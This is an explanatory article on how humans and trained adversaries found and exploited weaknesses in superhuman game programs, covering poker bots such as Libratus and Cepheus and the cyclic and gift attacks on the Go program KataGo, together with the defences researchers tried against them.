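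In the spring of 2015, four professionals beat Claudico, a no-limit program from Carnegie Mellon University. Jason Les, one of the four, explained in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that Claudico limped (called from the small blind instead of raising) with too many bad hands. This gave away when its cards were weak. Limping can be sound, and Claudico's much stronger successor also did it, but Claudico limped with the wrong mixture of hands.

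This match is probably the best case of people exploiting a leading poker program, though it is still not certain. The professionals won $732,713 over 80,000 hands, or about 92 mbb/g, but Carnegie Mellon University noted that the margin was not statistically significant. Business Insider reported that Les had beaten the program in the end, but according to the university's tally he finished $80,482 behind.

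No-limit results take more hands to settle because the pots can get much bigger. The published results of Carnegie Mellon's next match imply a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand, so confirming an edge of 50 mbb/g would take about 210,000 hands, compared with 27,000 in limit. The professionals' win over Claudico was about 1.9 standard deviations above zero. This exceeds the 1.64 needed to confirm an edge for the professionals but falls just short of the 1.96 needed in a stricter test that allows for either side being better. The professionals probably had a real advantage.

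### The search for holes in Libratus

Carnegie Mellon's next no-limit program, Libratus, played Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou in January 2017. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Few human opponents of a game-playing program have had better conditions for finding an exploit. The university gave them records of each day's hands, which they studied together every night. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 of the prize money depended on their results. Sandholm and Brown (2017) explained in *Science AMA Series* that the players could also look for clues in how long Libratus took to act, while Libratus ignored such clues about them.

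Libratus led from the start, but by the end of the sixth day the professionals had closed the gap to less than $50,000. That evening they agreed to reraise with every hand, which they would never have done in their normal online games. According to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), they thought, based on the hand records, that a reraise of one particular size would work well. They tried it for a whole day and lost heavily. Les and Kim thought bad luck was partly responsible, and they may well have been right.

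The professionals normally play with software that displays statistics about an opponent's habits, but they did not have it in Pittsburgh. McAulay said that without the numbers, "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not." If Libratus seemed to be folding less often, they kept to their plan until they could review the day's hands in the evening, which cost them a lot of money.

The players could not have learned much about whether a plan worked from one day's hands. The group played about 6,000 hands a day, which left a standard deviation of around 180 mbb/g in the daily average. A plan that gained 100 mbb/g would have looked like a failure on more than a quarter of days. The records were more useful for finding out how often Libratus folded or called in common situations, because those frequencies depend less on who wins the big pots.

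Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, or 147 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game) with a $100 big blind. Brown and Sandholm calculated that a margin this large would occur by luck in about one in 5,000 matches between equally skilled players. In *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, Kim told Aupperlee that whenever the group thought it had found a hole, either the hole had never existed or Libratus had patched it.

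### What Libratus computed overnight

Libratus could not store a strategy for all 10^161 situations, so Brown and Sandholm first had it solve a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction. The abstraction included only some of the possible bets. In the last two betting rounds, it also treated similar hands as identical, sorting 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. Libratus used a form of self-play to compute a strategy for this smaller game, called the blueprint.

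In the first two rounds, Libratus usually followed the blueprint and rounded any unfamiliar bet to a nearby size that the blueprint included. In the last two rounds, it used a supercomputer instead of following the blueprint directly. The supercomputer worked out a more detailed strategy for the current situation, based on the exact cards and the opponent's exact bet.

Rounding bet sizes creates a weakness. Suppose the pot is $100 and the opponent bets $100. A player who calls risks $100 to win $200, which is profitable if the call wins more than a third of the time. If the opponent bets $150 instead, the caller risks $150 to win $250 and needs to win 37.5% of the time. A program that treats $150 as $100 will call with hands that win, say, 34% of the time, and lose an average of about $14 per call. An opponent who finds the right bet size can exploit this error repeatedly. When Brown and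 Sandholm tested a version of poker small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, a program that rounded an unfamiliar bet was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. Solving the situation afresh, as Libratus did in the later rounds, reduced this to 119 mbb/g.

The overnight repairs dealt with rounding in the first betting round. After each day's play, an algorithm chose three bet sizes based on how often the four professionals had used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. The supercomputer then spent the night computing a strategy for the play that followed each one. If the calculation had converged enough by morning, Libratus added the new branch to its blueprint and no longer had to round that bet. Repairing a large hole sometimes took more than one night.

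Most poker programs that learned during a match had tried to find mistakes in their opponents' play. Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide which part of its own strategy to improve. It computed the improvement by solving for strong play against any opponent, so the improvement would also work against players who weren't in the match. Brown and Sandholm also allowed a riskier version, which assumed that the opponent would always choose the new bet size, but Libratus used it only where the opponents made that bet most of the time.

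The algorithm in the *Science* paper did not check whether a bet size was making the professionals money. A size could qualify because they used it often and it was missing from the blueprint, even if it was losing them chips. Tuomas Sandholm described the process, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, as finding the holes that the professionals had "identified and exploited", but a repair by Libratus does not show that they had found a profitable exploit. Kim's two explanations therefore remain impossible to separate.

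The professionals responded to Libratus's strength late in the hand by betting more aggressively early on. This was sensible, since Libratus still rounded bet sizes in the early rounds, but it also gave the repair algorithm more of the data it needed.

It is hard to say how much the repairs contributed to the win, because Brown and Sandholm did not also run the match with a version of Libratus that made no repairs. If Libratus had been 147 mbb/g better than its opponents throughout, it should have been about $530,000 ahead after six days at an even pace. It was less than $50,000 ahead, which would take fairly bad luck, around 1.8 standard deviations. This fits with Libratus having improved, but the professionals also got tired, and their reraising plan may have been bad.

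OpenAI had repaired its one-on-one Dota 2 agent in a similar way, by adding the early magic wand to the agent's training. Nobody had to diagnose Libratus's problem, and the repair was ready the next day, but it required a supercomputer and a record of what the attackers were doing. A copy that people could download and study in private would have had neither. No such copy exists, because Brown and Sandholm decided that releasing the code was too risky while people play the game for money.

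### How local best response attacks a program

The professionals had to guess at Libratus's weaknesses from the hands they saw. Lisý and Bowling's method, local best response, has a large advantage over them because it can look up how a program would play any private cards in the current situation.

There are 1,326 combinations of two private cards. At the start of a hand, local best response assigns equal probability to every combination that does not include its own cards. Each time the program acts, local best response multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance that the program would have acted that way with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the program always raises with a pair of aces but only a tenth of the time with a seven and a two, a raise makes the aces ten times as likely as before, relative to the seven and two.

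It then has to choose an action. An exact best response would consider everything that could happen in the rest of the hand, but local best response assumes that the program will either fold immediately or that nobody will bet again. If the pot is P and there is no bet to call, the expected gain from betting an amount a is

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a],

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the chance of winning if it does not. For example, take a pot of 100 chips and a hand that has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 30 chips. Now suppose that a bet of 100 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and that the hand wins only 20% of the time when the program stays in. The bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (40 − 80) = 44 chips, so local best response makes it.

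This is a crude way to play poker. It nevertheless won enormous amounts from four programs that had entered the main annual competition for poker software. The table shows its average winnings in mbb/g with different choices of bets:

| Program | Only folding and calling | Also pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
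| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

Folding every hand would have lost 750 mbb/g, so a program that lost more than 3,000 could have cut its losses by over three quarters by never playing a hand. Hyperborean 2013 lost more than 750 even to an opponent that never bet. Yet less than 24 mbb/g had separated the top three programs in their matches against each other in the 2016 competition. Of the two 2016 programs they tested, Lisý and Bowling found Act1 less exploitable than Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten it directly.

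Lisý and Bowling concluded that most of the losses came from grouping cards. A program that treats two different hands as the same must play them the same way, and an opponent that knows its own cards exactly can profit from the difference. Unusual bet sizes were a smaller problem. Such programs almost always prepare for pot-sized and all-in bets, so there was little to round.

The two right-hand columns come from tests in which local best response only checked or called in the first two rounds. When it could use its 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won 619 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013 instead of 5,062. It bet too much too early because its simple assumption about the rest of the hand ignores the information gained by waiting. A small change to the attack raised the measured weakness eightfold, and a better attack might raise it further.

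No human could win 3 or 4 big blinds a hand from these programs in the same way, because a human cannot look up what a program would do with every possible hand. The four professionals won about 0.09 big blinds a hand (92 mbb/g) from Claudico, whose predecessor Tartanian7 also worked by grouping cards. The comparison is loose because the programs differ, but it suggests that people were finding only a small part of the programs' weaknesses.

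### Cepheus and a lifetime of play

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. The game is small enough that Cepheus has a strategy for every decision, without grouping cards.

They computed this strategy with CFR+, a method in which two copies of the program play each other repeatedly. At each decision, CFR+ keeps a running total of regret for every action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the program's current mixture of actions. The program then chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals. CFR+ resets any negative total to zero, so the program can return to an action that has looked bad for a long time as soon as it proves useful. In a two-player zero-sum game, this kind of process approaches perfect play.

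Compression cut the storage needed for the calculation from 262 terabytes to under 11. Two hundred computers then went through the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days.

Bowling and colleagues then calculated the exact best response to the finished strategy by finding the action that would win the most from Cepheus at every decision. A player using this response wins 0.986 mbb/g. No other attack can win more on average, including any that a person might discover later. The calculation also showed that, under perfect play, the player with the small blind wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, which the other player gets back when they swap positions.

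An exploitability of 0.986 is still above zero, so Bowling and colleagues asked whether anybody could ever notice. Suppose someone plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and never makes a mistake against Cepheus. That comes to

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 ≈ 61.3 million hands.

With the same standard deviation of 5 big blinds, the smallest edge that this many hands could confirm at 95% confidence is

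1.64 × 5 / √61,300,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mbb/g.

Cepheus's exploitability is just below that, so the paper calls the game "essentially" solved. The perfect opponent would probably be ahead after those 70 years. But the expected profit is about 60,000 big blinds with a standard deviation of 39,000, so the opponent would have roughly a 6% chance of being behind. A real person would make mistakes and do worse.

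Cepheus also made it possible to see how little matches had revealed about older limit programs. Each program in this table played two million hands against it:

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |

Cepheus is not designed to exploit its opponents, so it won far less than a best response would have. A normal match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, larger than any of these losses, so it could not have distinguished Polaris from a nearly perfect player. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris 2008 had, but was almost twice as exploitable. Its developers had solved the game in separate pieces, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the whole.

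Over two years, visitors to the Cepheus project's website played 3.56 million hands against the program under 39,564 usernames, and lost 170 mbb/g on average. Most did not complete even one match of 100 hands, so this average is weak evidence about strong players. Bowling and colleagues therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each player's hands into two sets. They ranked the players on one set and measured their results only on the other, so that luck which had put a player in the top group would not count in the measurement.

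The best fifth still lost 87 mbb/g, and the worst fifth lost 225. The same method would have been a good test for the ten professionals at the casino machine. After a winning week, a player would write down the strategy, play another 27,000 hands with it and count only the results of those hands.

### Why no-limit has no such bound

Calculating an exact best response means going through the whole game, which took Cepheus's computers about an hour per pass. At that speed, one pass through the no-limit game would take around 10^148 hours, so this method could not confirm that a perfect no-limit strategy was perfect.

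Local best response works in the no-limit game, but it shows only the minimum amount by which a program can be exploited. If it wins nothing, the program may be safe, or the attack may be too simple. All attacks have this limitation, including the known ones on the Go program KataGo.

Brown and Sandholm proved a guarantee for the calculations that Libratus made during a hand. To work out a new strategy for part of the game, Libratus estimated how much the opponent could expect to win there with each possible hand. If none of these estimates is off by more than Δ, the program's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than the lowest it could achieve by changing its strategy only in those parts of the game. However, nobody knows Δ for the full game, and the guarantee does not cover mistakes elsewhere in the blueprint. Sandholm and Brown said that exact game-theoretic play would be unbeatable, and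 that Libratus only approximated it.

Another no-limit program, DeepStack, played 11 professionals for 3,000 hands each and beat ten of them by statistically significant margins, according to Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans*. The results are strong evidence that it played better than those ten, but they provide little evidence about whether it could be exploited, because 3,000 hands over four weeks gave each player little chance to test one idea after another.

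A program that nearly solves a smaller no-limit game can still lose heavily to bet sizes left out of that game. Lisý and Bowling tested one that kept every card distinct but allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and go all in. Against an opponent with the same four actions, its exact exploitability was just 90 mbb/g, and local best response lost to it by 536 mbb/g. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g. Rounding the unfamiliar bets more carefully reduced this only to about 1,981 mbb/g.

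## KataGo and the people who learned to beat it

In Go, a computer search found a plan that people can learn, unlike the automated attack on the poker programs, which was no use to human players. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest Go program anyone could download. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on their team, studied the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, used its plan to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began repairing the weakness in December 2022, but newly trained attackers continued to beat the repaired versions.

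### How stones are captured

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

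Players can protect a group by surrounding empty points, called eyes. A player normally can't put a stone where it would have no liberties unless the move captures something. The opponent can therefore fill a group's only eye as the last step of capturing it, but a group with two eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it. Players usually leave dead stones on the board, since capturing them would waste moves.

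If two groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties. A player who loses a large group this way usually loses the game. Losing 40 stones puts a player behind by about 80 points, because 40 points on the board go to the opponent instead.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search tries promising moves and likely replies, and the network evaluates the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and each visit adds roughly one position to the tree of possible continuations. With one visit per move, KataGo chooses moves using only the network's output for the current position, without looking ahead.

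KataGo learned by self-play. In a 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explained that he trains the network to predict the moves the search chose, because the search plays better than the network alone. A better network then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues estimated that without search, the network they attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

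Search corrects a mistake by the network only if it reaches the consequences. Suppose the network wrongly rates a group as safe and the capture is still 20 moves away. With three plausible moves on each turn, there are about 3.5 billion ways to continue. KataGo can explore only a tiny fraction of these, and it uses the same network to choose which ones. Most of the lines it explores end well before the capture, in positions where the network still rates the group as safe.

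### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against frozen copies of KataGo instead of copies of itself. In self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, but those predictions are wrong when the opponent is a different program. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to use the adversary's network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's replies.

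The researchers started the adversary's network with random weights, partly so that it would learn to exploit weaknesses instead of becoming a better Go player. An untrained network would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn little. The KataGo project publishes versions from its whole training history, so the researchers first trained the adversary against an early, weak one. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search more.

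The first result was a trick called the pass attack. The adversary took one corner and let KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It then left a few stones in KataGo's area and passed, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and KataGo had won. But the computer rules remove only stones that are certain to be dead, and an empty area counts for a player only if it doesn't touch any of the opponent's stones. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's empty territory didn't count, and the adversary won with its corner.

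This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), some Go players doubted that it was a real exploit, because it works only under computer scoring. The researchers replied that KataGo had mostly trained under those rules and had never learned how humans score a game. Both arguments are reasonable, but the trick was of little use to human players. When the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games.

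The researchers started again with this rule in place, and the new adversary found a different weakness, the cyclic attack. Its training took 2,223 days of work for one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, or about six years. That was 14% of KataGo's own training. These are its results against KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
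|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move throughout. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The rates in the last two rows are also less certain. With 50 games, a measured rate of 72% fits a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

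The amateur who beat this adversary was Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his two wins, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary's search assumed that Wang would play like KataGo, which probably made it play worse. But the researchers also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, and other novices beat it there too.

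### The cyclic attack step by step

The adversary starts the attack by placing some stones in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds them, and the group looks lost. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which the adversary otherwise played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The researchers suspect that this makes the later steps easier, because a program that is strong in an area can safely ignore a few moves there.

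KataGo's surrounding stones then join into a closed ring. The adversary's stones inside it look dead, but they still have some liberties. At move 74 of the same game, the adversary began to surround the ring, using stones that had also looked dead. This took more than 100 moves. KataGo often had time to save the ring by capturing the stones inside it or connecting it to safe stones elsewhere, but played other moves. Finally the adversary filled the ring's last liberty and captured it.

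For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, even though the ring may have been impossible to save for many moves.

The network misjudges whether the ring is safe. Wu studied this by changing positions slightly and watching another of KataGo's outputs, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. The prediction went badly wrong when he added a connection that closed a group into a ring, but not when he only surrounded a group. Posting as lightvector, he described these tests in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on positions with a ring and almost identical ones without it. The activity was similar up to a certain layer, then clearly different in a few parts of the next.

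Wu thinks the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves. For example, players can often tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more, they can usually destroy the eye. But a looped group can live with two eyes that both look false by this rule. Such groups confuse people at first too, though they usually understand after a short explanation.

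This explains why rings are unusual, but not exactly why KataGo evaluates them as safe. One possibility is that it counts the same eye twice. In many networks of this kind, each layer passes information only between nearby points, so information about an eye has to travel along the group. If it arrives from two directions, that would normally mean an ordinary group has two eyes, but in a ring, information about a single eye could arrive from both sides. Wu stressed that his own explanation was not proven, and double counting is even more speculative.

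### Pelrine's games

Pelrine learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that the researchers did not run and that was the strongest on the Go server KGS at the time. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least 14 games in only about one of every 2,000 15-game matches, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

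Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, so it had nine stones on the board before he played his first. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with this advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, received a two-stone handicap when he played KataGo in July 2026. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued that handicap at about 17 points and described how Shin kept the game simple to protect his lead. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won the match 2–1. Shin won by playing very good Go, whereas Pelrine could give away a much larger handicap because a captured ring is worth so many points.

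Pelrine also used the attack to beat a different program, Leela Zero. He beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Without further training, the AI adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's games and the adversary's may have used different settings, but the gap is large. Pelrine understood the general plan and could adjust it when an opponent replied differently, whereas the adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves.

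A machine found the exploit in Go and a person then carried it out, whereas people found the winning strategies in Dota 2 by playing. People had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

Part of the weakness was already known, however. Wu wrote in the forum thread that the problem with rings was first noticed in about 2020 or 2021, and that he had then found the same mistake in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. But no one had found a way to make a program build a ring in a real game and then fail to defend it. A human would have had trouble discovering this by trial and error, because someone trying to surround a ring would fall far behind, and KataGo's own evaluation would show them losing until almost the last move. The adversary could learn from millions of moves of apparently terrible play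 because only the final result counted in its training.

### Variants found by other players

Once the attack was public, players didn't need to be experts to use it. One participant in the forum thread mentioned a 5 kyu player, an ordinary club level well below Pelrine's, who had reported using it successfully on the Online Go Server. Gleave and colleagues linked to wins by other Go enthusiasts against two more programs, Sai and Tencent's Fine Art. These reports confirm that people could copy the attack, but they don't give win rates.

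There is also some evidence that players found variants themselves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that online players found other arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged, and that Wu added these to its training. A player in Lantz's *Go Lives* says this continues on a Discord server for computer Go, where people report positions that KataGo gets wrong so that it can train on them.

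Finding a position that KataGo misjudges is easier than finding a way to win. A player can set up any position on a computer, change one stone at a time and watch KataGo's evaluation. To win a game, the player also needs KataGo to keep playing moves that allow the plan to work, for a hundred moves or more. The online players contributed to the repairs, but it is unclear whether any of them developed a new attack from start to finish without learning from a trained adversary's games.

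### The repair of December 2022

In mid-December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo then played out both sides and learned who won. Wu kept the share small so that KataGo would learn about rings without getting worse at normal Go. As players reported more positions, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

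KataGo had to learn about the attack backwards, starting with which late positions were lost. Its search could then recognise the danger from slightly earlier positions, and the next network could learn from that. In the forum thread, Wu wrote that a newer network had improved mainly in positions a few moves before the capture, so an attacker who made the ring's capture inevitable much earlier could probably still win.

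By May 2023, the original adversary rarely beat KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against a network from that month, even though KataGo did not search at all. When KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, it won all 50 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, using about half as much computation as in its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the same KataGo network at 4,096 visits, much less than the earlier 97.3%, so the repair had made KataGo harder to attack. But the adversary still captured rings, setting them up slightly differently, so KataGo had not learned to judge rings in general.

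### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to make a Go program more robust. The first was Wu's method of training on constructed positions, which they tested on KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The second was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design that most language models use. For each defence, they trained new attackers against the finished program:

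| Defended program | Attack | KataGo-style visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% |
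| Transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The original adversary never beat the December 2023 network, and the program that had been through nine rounds also defended well against it. Defending against a known attack was fairly easy in every case, but new attacks still succeeded, mostly by capturing another kind of ring.

### The gift attack

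One of the new attacks, the gift attack, uses the superko rule instead of a ring. The rule forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary starts with a group that should be dead. KataGo then plays a pointless stone next to another of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but it can't because that would repeat an earlier position. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye, which saves its group.

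*Positional adversarial training* follows one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. KataGo made the same mistake at move 344, which saved one of the adversary's groups, and again at move 366 on the other side of the board, which lost KataGo the game.

In a discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' blog post about these defences, Wu called this a blind spot only two or three moves deep. Similar shapes occur in ordinary games, where players place the stones in a different order and the sacrifice does no harm. He found that KataGo's network made the same predictions in these positions whichever superko rule was in force. It had apparently learned to ignore the rule, which makes no difference in nearly every position.

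More search fixes this mistake more easily than the mistakes with rings because it is so short. The attack won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play, but it did much worse when KataGo searched a lot more.

Pelrine copied the gift attack too, but only against KataGo playing with one visit, meaning without any search. KataGo made the mistake in two of the three places he set up for it. At 256 and 512 visits, he could build the right positions, but KataGo did not offer the stones. The researchers suspect that the rest of the board has to be balanced precisely, so that KataGo rates no other move much higher. A trained adversary can learn that balance over many games, while a person has little to guide them. The gift attack is therefore a serious threat from a computer attacker, but so far only a minor one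 from people.

### Copying the newer cyclic attacks

Pelrine had more success with the new cyclic attacks, though he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with one. In the failed games, KataGo responded to the danger just in time. He solved this by making his last threat a move that was also valuable for another reason. It took away one of the ring's liberties and also threatened to cut off and capture some stones attached to the ring. Connecting those stones would have lost the whole ring at once. KataGo avoided that, but then missed its last chance to save the ring.

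The attack with the larger ring was easier to copy. Pelrine lost twice with it and then beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. He adapted the adversary's attack, combining a large ring with two features that had helped in earlier attacks, an eye for the ring and plenty of liberties for the stones around it. These are single wins after several losses, so they are weak evidence of how often he could win, and they fall far short of his 14 wins in 15 games against the unrepaired bot. The repairs had made the exploit much harder for a human to carry out, but still possible.

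### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair depended on people finding and adding new positions, a process Tseng and colleagues tried to automate. In each round, they trained the defender on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest ordinary self-play. Then they froze the defender and trained the adversary until it won again or used up its allotted compute.

The defender soon learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But each new adversary found another kind of ring, some larger or in a different place, with different shapes of stones inside. The defender seemed to learn each kind almost separately, although a human would defend against all of them in much the same way.

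After the ninth round, the researchers trained another adversary that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. It learned the atari attack, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. *Iterated adversarial training* explains that this attack gets the defender to build its ring partly from bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them, and it is normally a very safe connection. The adversary then threatens to split the joints. The adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the defender's computation.

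The atari attack won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, but the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits. As with the poker programs, one attacker's poor result is little evidence that the defence will stop another.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, but that this would require a way to produce them with much less computation.

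### A transformer makes the same mistake

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack all used, or probably used, convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu and gwern had both suspected that this design caused the vulnerability. In a transformer, every point can draw on information from every other point within a single layer, so a ring should be easier to recognise.

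Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play to find out. The transformer won two of three games against Go professionals, and they estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won only 2.5% of games at 512 visits, but it can't have won them by playing better Go, because it loses to novices. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine could also carry out this attack by hand.

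The result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone are to blame, and it is evidence against double counting as the full explanation. But the transformer was weaker than KataGo and had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would judge rings correctly. They also cite a network combining both designs that made fewer mistakes than a convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still made some. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, which proposes such a combined network, describes rings as a pattern that most programs like KataGo misjudge.

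### KataGo in 2026

In the interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he called the problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in how many other groups are fighting around them. There are far too many combinations to cover with examples, so some arrangement will still fool the network. According to a note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a small network from 2025 may be even weaker than other Go networks in fights between very large groups.

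KataGo has become much stronger since the last published attacks. Its website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and the project released transformer networks around early August. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But neither page gives results against cyclic attacks. The ratings on KataGo's website come from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to try to trap each other's rings.

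Nobody seems to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was one of the smaller ones, and KataGo had released the first of a larger series that month. The new transformers may be more robust than the transformer in their study, because they are stronger and probably learned from many more positions with rings. Still, every earlier repair stopped the known attack and failed against a new one. The original plan would probably lose to today's KataGo most of the time, but a new adversary with enough training could probably still find a ring that works.

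Ke Jie, a top professional who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that players could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reported that he credited weak programs with finding the method and said people could win with it even after giving a program nine stones. His description closely matches what Pelrine did before the repairs. Ke did not say which program or version he meant, so he may have been describing the old exploit rather than a recent win.

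## Why self-play leaves weaknesses that people can find

Self-play trains an agent in the situations that arise against copies of itself, so it gets little or no practice against anything those copies never do. KataGo, for example, played against itself for years without learning to defend a ring of its own stones. One form of self-play provably leaves no such gaps, but it is practical only in small games. The methods that produced OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and KataGo relax its conditions, and most of the exploits that people used can be traced to one of the relaxed conditions.

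### Fictitious play and its conditions

In fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951, each new version of a player learns a best response to its opponent's average strategy so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) explains that in two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium strategy in such a game has an exploitability of zero.

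Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. Suppose each version trains only against the latest one, starting with an agent that always throws rock. The second version learns to always throw paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again, which makes it identical to the first. Every version beats its predecessor in every round, but the versions don't improve overall, since each has an exploitability of 1.

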